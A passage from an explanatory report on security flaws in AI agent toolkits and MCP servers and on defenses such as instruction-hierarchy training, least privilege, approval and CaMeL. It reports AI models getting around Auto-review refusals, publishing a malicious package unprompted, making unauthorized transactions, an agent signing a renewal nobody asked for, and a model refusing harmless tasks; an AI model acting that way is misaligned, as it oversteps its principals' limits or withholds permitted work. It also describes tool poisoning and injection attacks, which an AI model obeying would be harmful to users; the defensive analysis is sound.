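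Other companies made the same choice as Anthropic. OX lists LangChain, Amazon's cloud division, NVIDIA and the makers of several coding agents among those that rejected its reports. Some replied that their product is supposed to let users run code, and others said that developers are responsible for how they use a library. A few pointed to their sandboxes. OX accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data but noted that an intruder could still steal computing power.

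The best argument for OX's position is that so many teams made the same mistake. Besides the twelve products in its advisory, OX lists five earlier cases that other researchers had reported separately, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. When so many developers misuse a function in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause. Two of OX's other proposals would also avoid the need to tell good commands from bad ones. The SDK could start only programs described in advance in a manifest, or require developers to switch on a clearly labeled dangerous mode before a command may include variable input. Either change would break some existing programs, but the MCP maintainers accepted such breakage for other improvements in July 2026.

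Model Context Protocol's security policy counts injection flaws in the official SDKs as vulnerabilities, but excludes behaviors it lists as intentional, including some attacks between the client and server on a STDIO connection. That exclusion makes sense when a user has chosen to run the local program, but less so when a settings page on the internet lets a stranger choose the program.

OX is therefore right that the default is too easy to misuse, but it overstates the problem by treating every copy of the SDK as vulnerable. OX also had a product to promote, as the same announcement told customers that its platform now detects this mistake in their code. That is a reason to be wary of the 200,000 figure, but there is less reason to doubt the CVEs, because several of the makers confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

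### Unchecked values in Anthropic's own SDKs

An argument injection flaw in the Python version of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, CVE-2026-96620, became public in October 2026. The SDK can resume an earlier session when the developer supplies its identifier. Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026) explains that the SDK passed this identifier to the Claude command-line program without checking it, so the program could treat a specially written identifier as one of its own options.

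An attacker could use the flaw to load settings the developer never chose, including the definition of an MCP server. The command in that definition would run as soon as the program started, which could bypass the SDK's permission controls. Anthropic has released a fixed version.

The flaw affects only applications that accept the session identifier from an untrusted source. The shop would be exposed if its website took the identifier from the customer's browser, but not if it looked the identifier up in its own database after the customer logged in. As in the STDIO dispute, developers could have protected themselves by checking their input. But Anthropic was right to fix this flaw itself, because a developer who fills in a command field knows that something will run, and nobody would expect that of a session identifier.

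An earlier case, CVE-2026-35022, is less clear. Claude Code and the Agent SDK have settings that name a helper program for obtaining login credentials, and they ran the values of these settings as commands without checking them. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via Authentication Helper* scores the flaw at 9.3 and lists Claude Code up to version 2.1.91 and the Python Agent SDK up to 0.1.55 as affected, but OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-35022*, marks it as disputed. These settings are meant to run a helper, so the disagreement is probably again about who can write to them. An attacker who can already edit a developer's settings may have other ways to do harm, but an automated build system that takes its settings from outsiders' contributions would be in real danger.

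Another flaw came from file permissions. Anthropic's general Python library for the Claude models includes a tool that saves an agent's memory in local files. According to PT Security's *Anthropic · Claude Sdk For Python · CVE-2026-34450*, other users of the same computer could read these files by default, and in many containers they could also change them. If the shop shared a machine with another business, someone at that business could have read the agent's notes about customers or added a false refund rule. Version 0.86.0 introduced the flaw, and version 0.87.0 fixed it.

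### Coding agents and Git settings

Git is a program that records the history of a project's files. Each project folder it tracks, called a repository, has its own settings, and one of these can specify a command for Git to run when it checks which files have changed. Coding agents run this check in the background, often as soon as they start. If an attacker has prepared the repository, the check can run the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

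In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight such flaws in seven coding agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the commands ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without a request for approval.

| Coding agent | State of the fix at disclosure |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
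| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program, and in the desktop apps |
| Cursor | Fixed |
| Claude Code | One route fixed by version 2.1.196, another still open in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Still open in version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Still open in version 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Still open in version 1.0.13 |

OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. When several groups find the same flaw independently, attackers may well find it too. OpenAI acknowledged in the CVE-2026-19592 record that an attacker's code could read, change or delete a user's files.

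Cloning a repository, the usual way to obtain one, doesn't expose a developer because Git doesn't copy these settings. They survive only if the whole folder arrives as files, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive. A developer at the shop would be at risk after unpacking a contractor's archive and starting a coding agent inside the unpacked folder. The flaw in goose had a severity score of 7.0, and the others had no score when Manifold disclosed them.

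Better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped. In goose, according to the project's advisory, the command ran before the program contacted the model. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had answered whether to trust the folder, so the trust prompt offered little protection against the folder's contents.

Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, found that the widely used Visual Studio Code and JetBrains families of code editors once had the same weakness in their trust prompts. In November 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer ran one of these Git commands before the user answered the trust prompt, but Manifold found the behavior again in a version from June 2026. A permanent automatic test, like those Dai and colleagues recommend for every powerful action, could have caught its return.

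### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source visual builder for agents, and IBM handles reports of its security flaws. In late October 2026, IBM published four flaws that affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) gives IBM's scores and descriptions for them.

| Flaw | Score | Does the attacker need an account? | Possible effect |
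|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Getting past the login |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Running code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few rights | Getting Langflow's built-in assistant to produce code that runs commands on the server |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Reading poorly protected credentials |

Langflow had a setting that logged every visitor in as an administrator without a password. It was still on by default in version 1.12.8, despite a warning in the code that it should be used only for development. The setting saves developers from typing a password on their own laptops, but on a server that others can reach, it gives them control of every agent there and any credentials those agents use.

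Langflow's makers had already tried to fix its automatic login, which OX's advisory had described as a way into the software. IBM traced one of the October flaws to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that earlier fixes had made the resulting login expire sooner, but Langflow still issued one to anonymous visitors.

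Langflow had other MCP flaws. An earlier IBM bulletin, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, describes weak checks on MCP commands, settings and permissions that could also let an attacker run commands on the server. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists version 1.11.0 as the fix for these flaws.

Only version 1.13.0 fixes the four October flaws, and IBM offers no workaround for anyone who can't upgrade. Version 1.12.8, a smaller update released the same day, fixes none of them. Version 1.13.0 also turns automatic login off by default, so anyone who relied on it has to prepare an account for password sign-in before upgrading or may be locked out.

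IBM doesn't say in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. Firms that had changed this default were probably safer, but they would still need the update.

### Data that runs as commands, and defaults made for one user

In most of these cases, software trusted data more than it should have, given the source. It could treat a session identifier as an option, or a downloaded project's settings as a command. Prompt injection also turns data into instructions, but these errors have ordinary fixes. The SDK can reject anything that isn't formatted as a session identifier, and a coding agent can configure Git to ignore commands in a repository's settings.

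The unsafe defaults all suit one person working alone on a private computer, where that person writes the configuration and no stranger can open the login page. They become dangerous when the same software moves to a public server or a shared machine, or receives files from elsewhere. Agent toolkits make that move easy, since a developer can try something on a laptop and give it to customers the same day. A default that was reasonable on the laptop may then expose the whole business, even if the code has not changed.

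A few well-publicized cases don't show that these are the most common flaws in agent toolkits. Security companies look for flaws with dramatic effects, and running commands on someone else's computer is one of the most dramatic.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

A toolkit without flaws can still connect to a harmful tool. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which the operator of an MCP server hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The application may show the user only the tool's name or a short summary, while the model receives the full description.

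A poisoned tool description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. All the descriptions are in the same prompt, so text from one server can change how the agent uses another server's tools. If the shop connected a currency converter with a poisoned description, the text could influence a refund made through the payment company's legitimate server. The converter's operator could also change the description after the shop has approved it, because clients fetch the list of tools again when it expires.

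Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on existing software but didn't report any victims. No single update can remove the weakness, since the model needs descriptions of tools to use them correctly. Reading a server's public code before connecting to it is only a partial check, because a remote server can run different code from what its public repository shows, as OX's research team lead points out in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed to The Hacker News.

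Broad permissions make a malicious server more dangerous. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an OX test of Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old, small model. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user gave permanent approval. The server then obtained a sensitive file without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that permanent approval is documented to work this way, and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The reply is accurate, but a user who approves access to one harmless file may not realize how much else the approval covers.

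A flaw in the coding agent OpenCode could let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's Windows computer during sign-in, before the agent had used any of the server's tools, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026). OpenCode's makers have fixed the flaw.

### The same request-forgery flaw in five servers

MCP servers that aren't malicious can have flaws too. Suppose the delivery company's server has a tool that downloads a customer's photo of a damaged parcel from a web address. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, an attacker could make it send a request to one of the company's internal systems, which outsiders can't reach directly. The request comes from inside the company's network, so the internal system may well trust it. Developers call this server-side request forgery.

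Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that the way agents use MCP servers makes this mistake likely, and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all make it. By October, five organizations had fixed cases he reported, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, listed in a public advisory as CVE-2026-14540 with a severity score of 8.0. Google added lists of permitted and blocked network addresses. It also added protection against attackers changing where a web address leads after the server has checked it.

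JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages, but only one checked that the address belonged to an approved website. The other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin rates it as medium severity and reports that the bank has fixed it.

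The other three fixes came from the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin also reports unresolved findings in five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

Mohiuddin thinks the five fixes confirm his prediction. They show that unrelated, well-funded teams make this mistake, but the cases came from a deliberate search, and Stanciuc doesn't report how many servers he checked without finding anything. Five cases would be alarming if he checked ten servers but fairly good news if he checked a thousand. Request forgery is also a familiar flaw in ordinary websites, so some MCP servers would have it even if agents didn't make it more likely. A researcher demonstrated all five flaws and reported them privately, and the resulting fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

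### Surveys of public servers

Surveys can better show how common a problem is if they measure the right thing. OX's autumn 2026 survey began with 15,465 servers listed in public MCP registries (five according to OX's article, though Muncaster names three). Removing duplicates left 5,095 hostnames, the names used to reach servers over the internet. OX's percentages are shares of these hostnames, not of the 15,465 servers in the headline.

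OX found that about 795 of the hostnames (15.6 percent) led to computers outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Location matters to a company that must keep its data in a particular country, but an address outside the United States isn't a security flaw, and a European company might prefer one. Another 23 hostnames, about 0.45 percent, used services that people typically use to make a personal computer reachable from the internet.

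Another 2.3 percent of hostnames, or roughly 117, no longer led anywhere. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from any agent still configured with the old address, and could answer them while posing as the old server. This is the most worrying finding in the survey, though it affects only about one hostname in 850.

All of these are exposure counts. OX checked where servers are and who could take over their names, but didn't test each server for faulty code. Its report's title, *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*, claims more than that. The registries omit private servers inside companies, and a count of hostnames can't show which servers agents use.

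Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Université Montpellier and Dartmouth College built a program called ToFu and used it to test 273 open-source MCP servers with 3,405 tools. Divya (2026) reports in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* that they verified 253 flaws, which affected 343 of the tools (10 percent) and 118 of the servers (43 percent).

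ToFu compares a tool's behavior with its description. A language model reads the description and chooses from a collection of 74 checks, since a file path needs different checks from a database query. ToFu then runs the tool on many varied inputs, a method called fuzzing, while ordinary software checks for violations. If a tool is described as reading only one folder but returns a file from another, that counts as a flaw even if the tool never crashes. The language model doesn't judge the results, which avoids the errors models make when grading.

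The 43 percent applies only to the servers in the study. Divya doesn't explain how the researchers chose them, and servers with public code may differ from the commercial ones that a delivery company would run. ToFu can also miss flaws that its 74 checks don't cover. A broken promise in a tool isn't always dangerous, though, because the agent's harness may block the harmful input or the tool may run in a sandbox. The researchers demonstrated flaws in software but didn't confirm that each installation was exploitable.

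Different methods produce very different rates. Muncaster cites a June 2025 study in which the security company Backslash analyzed 7,000 MCP servers and found severe flaws in around 70, or 1 percent. Backslash also found hundreds that were open to anyone on the same local network. ToFu's higher figure comes from testing each tool's behavior and counting any breach of its description, whereas Backslash's 1 percent covers only severe flaws. The 43-fold difference therefore doesn't measure how much servers changed in the sixteen months between the two studies.

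The ToFu researchers also showed that in six toolkits, including Google's ADK 2.0, LangGraph and Strands Agents, the harness could mistake text the model was only repeating for a real tool call. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool's arguments are safe just because they are correctly formatted.

### Flaws that attackers have used

The published evidence on the STDIO dispute, the Git settings and the request-forgery cases consists of demonstrations, exposure counts and fixes, but attackers have exploited several flaws in Langflow.

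The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited. By the end of October 2026, the catalog included six Langflow flaws, but none of the four in IBM's October bulletin. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes an early one, which let anyone run code on a Langflow server, even without an account. The flaw became public on April 7, 2025, and CISA added it to the catalog on May 5. Trent writes that attackers used it in ransomware campaigns, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment.

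The fix, version 1.3.0, was available when the flaw became public. Posts from November 2026 on Intruder's page describe an attacker still trying to exploit the flaw, apparently to steal keys for AI services. The attempt did no harm because it hit a decoy server that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Some real servers probably still have the flaw, since attackers would otherwise have little reason to keep trying it after eighteen months.

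Attackers have also exploited newer Langflow flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported on September 1 that attackers had begun using CVE-2026-0768, which again lets someone without an account run code. In August, CISA had added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog.

The catalog doesn't record how many firms were attacked or what they lost. Langflow may also attract attackers for reasons that don't apply to every toolkit, since it often runs on publicly accessible servers and can hold the keys to many other systems. Its record is still the clearest evidence that criminals attack software for building agents. They exploited missing logins and unchecked code, and didn't need to manipulate a model.

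## Which protections work, and how far?

Updating a toolkit fixes flaws such as Langflow's, but it doesn't stop hostile text in a ticket from steering a model. Training and guardrails are meant to keep the model from following such text, and permissions, sandboxes and human approval limit the damage if it does.

### Training models to rank instructions

The shop's refund rules and a customer's ticket reach the model labeled by rank, and training can make those labels more effective. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the intended behavior with sets. Let *B* be the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and *C* the set that would satisfy the next instruction down. The model should choose from *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap; otherwise, it should ignore the lower instruction and choose from *B*.

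Suppose the shop's rules allow refunds only for damaged goods, and a ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund a toaster that arrived intact. The agent can't follow both, so a model that applies the definition ignores the hidden instruction. But if the customer falsely writes that the toaster arrived cracked, the request doesn't conflict with the rules and the agent may pay, because ranking instructions doesn't protect against false information.

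Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained this behavior into a small model, GPT-5-Mini. Each task had a simple high-ranking rule, such as including the word "kiwi" in the reply. A second model wrote, tested and revised lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini's replies followed the rule, and reinforcement learning made replies that followed it more likely. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure so that the model couldn't score well by refusing everything suspicious.

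Retraining GPT-5-Mini raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, which still leaves a failure rate of nearly 12 percent. The training also made the model slightly less useful. Its replies beat those of an older model, o1, in 71 percent of comparisons before the training and 66 percent after. Its score on difficult science questions didn't change. In many of the 16 tests, a user tried to override the developer, so the results are weaker evidence of protection against text hidden in a ticket.

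OpenAI has since published results for that case too. It trains its larger models against an attacking model called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red learned by playing against other models for rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a reduction by a factor of about 18.

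Gray Swan found a smaller improvement in a test using 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train and test Astra, so its own test probably contained more attacks like those Astra had trained on. Gray Swan's result is the better guide for the shop, whose attackers won't be using GPT-Red.

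Resistance to prompt injection does little to stop an agent from overstepping on its own. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but in one of Anthropic's own security tests, the model published a malicious package to a public software registry without any attacker steering it.

### Guardrails

A guardrail can screen a ticket before the model reads it, a tool call before it runs, or a reply before it goes out. Some guardrails are fixed rules, and others are classifiers, usually small models trained to label text as hostile or harmless. Besides the guardrails in the agent toolkits, developers can use two tools from Meta, Prompt Guard, which looks for possible injections, and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several kinds of check.

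Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, of which 10 are hostile. Its classifier catches 90 percent of hostile tickets but flags 1 percent of genuine ones. It therefore catches nine attacks and delays about 100 genuine customers, so more than nine in ten flagged tickets are harmless. A stricter setting might catch the tenth attack but would delay more customers.

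Published results for added safeguards vary widely. Safeguards stopped nearly all the browser attacks that otherwise succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, but were much less effective at protecting the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. In the latter case, VentureBeat reports that attackers given up to 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

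Many defenses also look better in tests than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports defeating 12 published defenses by adapting the attacks to each one. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of testing for ten defenses and five models. It found that tests with a fixed set of attacks often overstate protection, and that most of the defenses either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure. Some defenses that restrict the agent's actions remained effective.

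Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user's request leaves the agent to work out what to do from the content it reads. "Deal with ticket 4127" is such a request. The shop could instead ask the agent to check whether the ticket reports damage and, if so, refund the price of that order. This adds no overhead at run time, but the shop then needs separate instructions for tickets about other problems.

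### Least privilege

The shop can limit its losses by restricting what the agent can do without anyone else's approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, calls the worst result the agent can cause on its own its "maximum completed effect". An agent that holds the shop's main payment credential might empty the account. If its credential can only refund each order once, to the card that paid for it and for no more than $100, the worst result is one wrong refund per order.

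The guide recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. For the shop, that means the payment code, which applies the same limits whatever led the agent to make the request. The platforms can hold a credential with narrow permissions and block unwanted tool calls, but the shop has to define the limits. The shop also loses some convenience, since a customer whose card has expired now has to wait for a member of staff.

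Least privilege doesn't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that pays invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It may try to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A cap on payments wouldn't catch this, but requiring approval for every new commitment would.

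### A separate identity for each agent

OpenAI's guide recommends that each agent have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and that its requests also identify the task and the person who started it. When a task begins, the agent receives a token for it. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action. For ticket 4127, the shop could issue a credential that allows a refund on one order and expires after five minutes.

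That credential is useless to anyone who steals it an hour later. The shop can also switch off the refund agent without locking out the refund clerk, and its records show which of them made a payment. OpenAI's Frontier and Google's registry help larger firms keep track of their agents.

A credential that expires after five minutes can still be used to issue a bad refund within that time. According to the guide, stopping a compromised agent takes two steps, because ending the task may leave a credential valid at another service, and revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way. The shop needs to be able to do both and should practice them before an incident.

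### Sandboxes, network limits and separated credentials

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can access, and network rules limit where they can send data. The two work best together, because a program that can read a customer list and contact any address can leak the list. OpenAI's guide warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls placed elsewhere.

The toolkits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support sandboxes. Strict network rules also block useful actions, such as downloading a missing software library or opening a photo that a customer has stored on an unapproved website.

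A sandbox doesn't stop harm done through approved tools. For example, an agent that handles refunds must be able to reach the payment company and reply to customers, so it can still issue a bad refund or leak an address. Researchers have also found flaws in shipped products that let isolation fail.

Even a sound sandbox can't protect a password stored inside it. When OpenAI added sandboxes to its SDK, it advised developers to assume that attackers will try to inject instructions and steal data. The SDK can therefore run the harness and the model's generated programs on separate computers, which helps keep credentials away from those programs, much as Anthropic's credential vault does. With either design, an attacker who controls a generated program can't simply copy the payment credential. But a hostile ticket may lead the agent to make a normal refund call, and the software holding the credential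 will carry it out.

### Gateways and permission rules

A gateway is a program that sits between a firm's agents and their tools. It checks each request against the firm's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. A firm can combine the gateway with a list of approved tools, so that an agent that finds a new tool can't use it until the firm approves it. The tool names in MCP's request headers make simple rules easier to apply.

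Gateways are useful when tools change. After an update, a connection that could only read the shop's calendar might also be able to send invitations. OpenAI's guide recommends blocking the new action until the person responsible for the tool has reviewed it. It also recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads private records and one that sends email may each be acceptable alone but together could leak those records.

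A gateway only controls requests that pass through it. If developers let an agent contact the payment company directly, the refund bypasses the gateway. The gateway also can't determine from the order number and amount whether the toaster was really broken.

Permission rules in the harness, such as those in Anthropic's SDK, serve the same purpose for a single agent. In OpenAI's Codex, the Auto-review feature uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it classifies as unsafe. This avoids interrupting the user, but the second model can make mistakes too.

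The first model may also try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs, nearly always by trying a similar command again. In 0.3 percent it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. GPT-6 Astra tried neither. A setting that a model can get around is therefore a weak way to enforce an important limit. OpenAI's guide says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically.

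### Human approval

A human reviewer can catch problems that a rule would miss, such as a refund for a parcel that the delivery company recorded as undamaged. The agent toolkits from OpenAI and Anthropic can both pause for approval. But each pause takes up a reviewer's time, and reviewers get into the habit of approving.

Suppose 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly tickets end in a refund. At one minute each, approving them all takes about 33 hours a month. Even if all ten hostile tickets reach the clerk, she sees 199 good refunds for every bad one. After days of good refunds she may stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) mentions a user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way an otherwise sound design can fail.

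The usual response is to require approval only for actions that can't be undone. OpenAI's guide similarly reserves stronger controls for changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant payments or messages to outsiders. If only 100 of the 2,000 refunds needed approval, the clerk would spend less than two hours a month on them and could check each one properly.

This is good advice, but the shop can't choose the 100 by reversibility alone. It can rarely get a refund back once it has paid, so all 2,000 might qualify. It would also have to consider the size of each payment. It could make more actions reversible, for example by holding refunds for a day so that staff can cancel them, though honest customers would then wait a day longer. Approval can stop an agent from sending a customer's private record, but by then the agent has already read it, and the information might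 leave by another permitted route.

The content of the approval request also matters, because "Allow the payment tool?" gives the clerk almost no information. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the record it changes and the destination. For the toaster, that would mean the amount, the order, the customer's card and the delivery record. Ordinary software should fill in these details, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

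Some published figures are for agents that decide for themselves when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask.

| Model and type of harm | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
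| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal and the newer one much less. It was part of the model's instructions, so the model could still fail to ask.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule gives developers a quick way to decide which agents need supervision. It lists three properties:

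- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with outsiders.

Meta argues that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: taking in text that could be hostile, reaching something valuable, and having an effect outside the session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval. Meta's reasoning is that a serious attack usually depends on all three.

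The shop's agent has all three. It reads strangers' tickets, looks up customers' orders and pays refunds. Removing A would mean accepting only text from trusted people, which makes no sense for customer support. Without B, the agent couldn't look up an order. The shop could most easily give up part of C by letting the agent prepare refunds for a clerk to approve. Meta's example travel assistant similarly has to ask before it books or pays. The agent would still save the clerk from reading the ticket and finding the order, but it could no longer settle claims when no clerk is working.

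Other agents lose less. Meta describes a research assistant that browses the web in a sandbox with no private data beyond the user's first request, and a coding agent that works on internal systems but reads only material from approved authors. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

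The rule's main advantage is that developers can check whether an agent follows it without knowing how well the model resists attacks. But it treats a $5 refund and a transfer of the shop's savings alike, since both count as C. It also covers only the most serious results of prompt injection. An agent with only two of the properties can still give a customer false information or make an expensive mistake by itself. Meta presents the rule as an addition to least privilege, not a replacement.

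### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which lets an agent use outside data without letting that data determine its actions. CaMeL develops Willison's idea of splitting planning and reading between two models. The privileged model plans from the trusted request and the tool descriptions and never receives outside content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

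For the kettle, the process would run as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program. It fetches the ticket, extracts the order number and the reported problem, looks up the order, and refunds the price if the problem is damage and the price is $100 or less.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, starts the program and fetches the ticket. It stores the customer's text where the privileged model can't see it.
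3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the order number and the problem.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and who may read them. It then makes the call or blocks it.

Hidden instructions in the ticket to refund a second order have no effect, because the program has no such step. This protection works even if nobody recognizes the attack. Programmatic tool calling also has a model write a program, but the same model then reads the result and plans the next step, so it doesn't separate planning from reading untrusted data.

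Outside text can still affect the values in the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that isolating the planning model may not stop an attacker from manipulating the data in a correctly chosen tool call. For instance, a misleading ticket might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong order number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on data and found that 49.1 percent succeeded with no defense, 25.0 percent with CaMeL's separation alone, and none with CaMeL's strictest data tracking. However, complete rules for that tracking are hard to write in practice.

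Strict tracking also covers indirect influence, such as when a customer's statement determines whether the program reaches the refund step. Because every refund at the shop depends on such a statement, a strict rule would probably send most refunds to a clerk, unless the program could rely on the delivery company's record instead.

### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents still complete under CaMeL. They ran five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

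The difficulty arises partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing any results. An ordinary agent can look up an order, notice that the record has an unusual format and adjust. A CaMeL agent needs to know the format beforehand, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added full descriptions of every tool's output. A support agent's loss might be larger than these averages, because customers often write about things that no program was written to handle. But the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models, so it may well shrink further.

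The same study found that if one CaMeL agent puts outside text into a request to another, the second agent's privileged model receives that text as a trusted instruction. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't protect the whole system. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

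| Protection | Average attack success rate | Average further loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

The attack figures come from a separate test with 949 cases per model. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks with no protection, so they weren't very hard for the newest models. The zero for multi-CaMeL is more convincing than a zero for a classifier, because the separation doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. But Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off the optional rules on data, so a firm that needs those rules would probably find that its agents complete fewer tasks than the table shows.

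Caution can also make a model less useful. In the test with attacks, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks even when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test's setting with prompt injection, in which case ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

*CaMeLoT* is another 2026 successor to CaMeL, which checks its rules while the program runs, just before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* also checks the plan itself, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A shop could use such a check to reject any plan that issues a refund before looking up the order.

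### The support agent, one measure at a time

Suppose the shop starts with a careless design, in which the agent has the main payment credential, can read every order and can run its own programs. Ten hostile tickets arrive each month, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent a month. Each row of the next table adds one measure to those above it. The table's numbers are illustrative.

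| Measure added | Remaining risk | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| A more resistant model, with a 0.5% success rate | About a 5% chance of a success each month, which could still empty the account | A few harmless requests refused |
| A guardrail that catches 90% of hostile tickets | About 0.5% if the two protections fail independently, and more if attackers adapt | About 100 honest customers delayed each month |
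| Refunds only to the original card, once per order and up to $100, and lookups only for the logged-in customer | A success costs at most $100 per order and exposes nobody else's data | Larger refunds and expired cards go to staff |
| No shell, file tools or open network access | Bad refunds through the normal tool | The agent can't write a program to add up 300 returns |
| A separate identity with short-lived credentials | Bad refunds while a credential is valid | More setup, and long tasks need new credentials |
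| Approval for refunds above $50 | Bad refunds of $50 or less, and larger ones that the clerk misses | The clerk's time, and slower refunds |
| CaMeL | False claims and manipulated data | Unusual tickets that need a change of plan |

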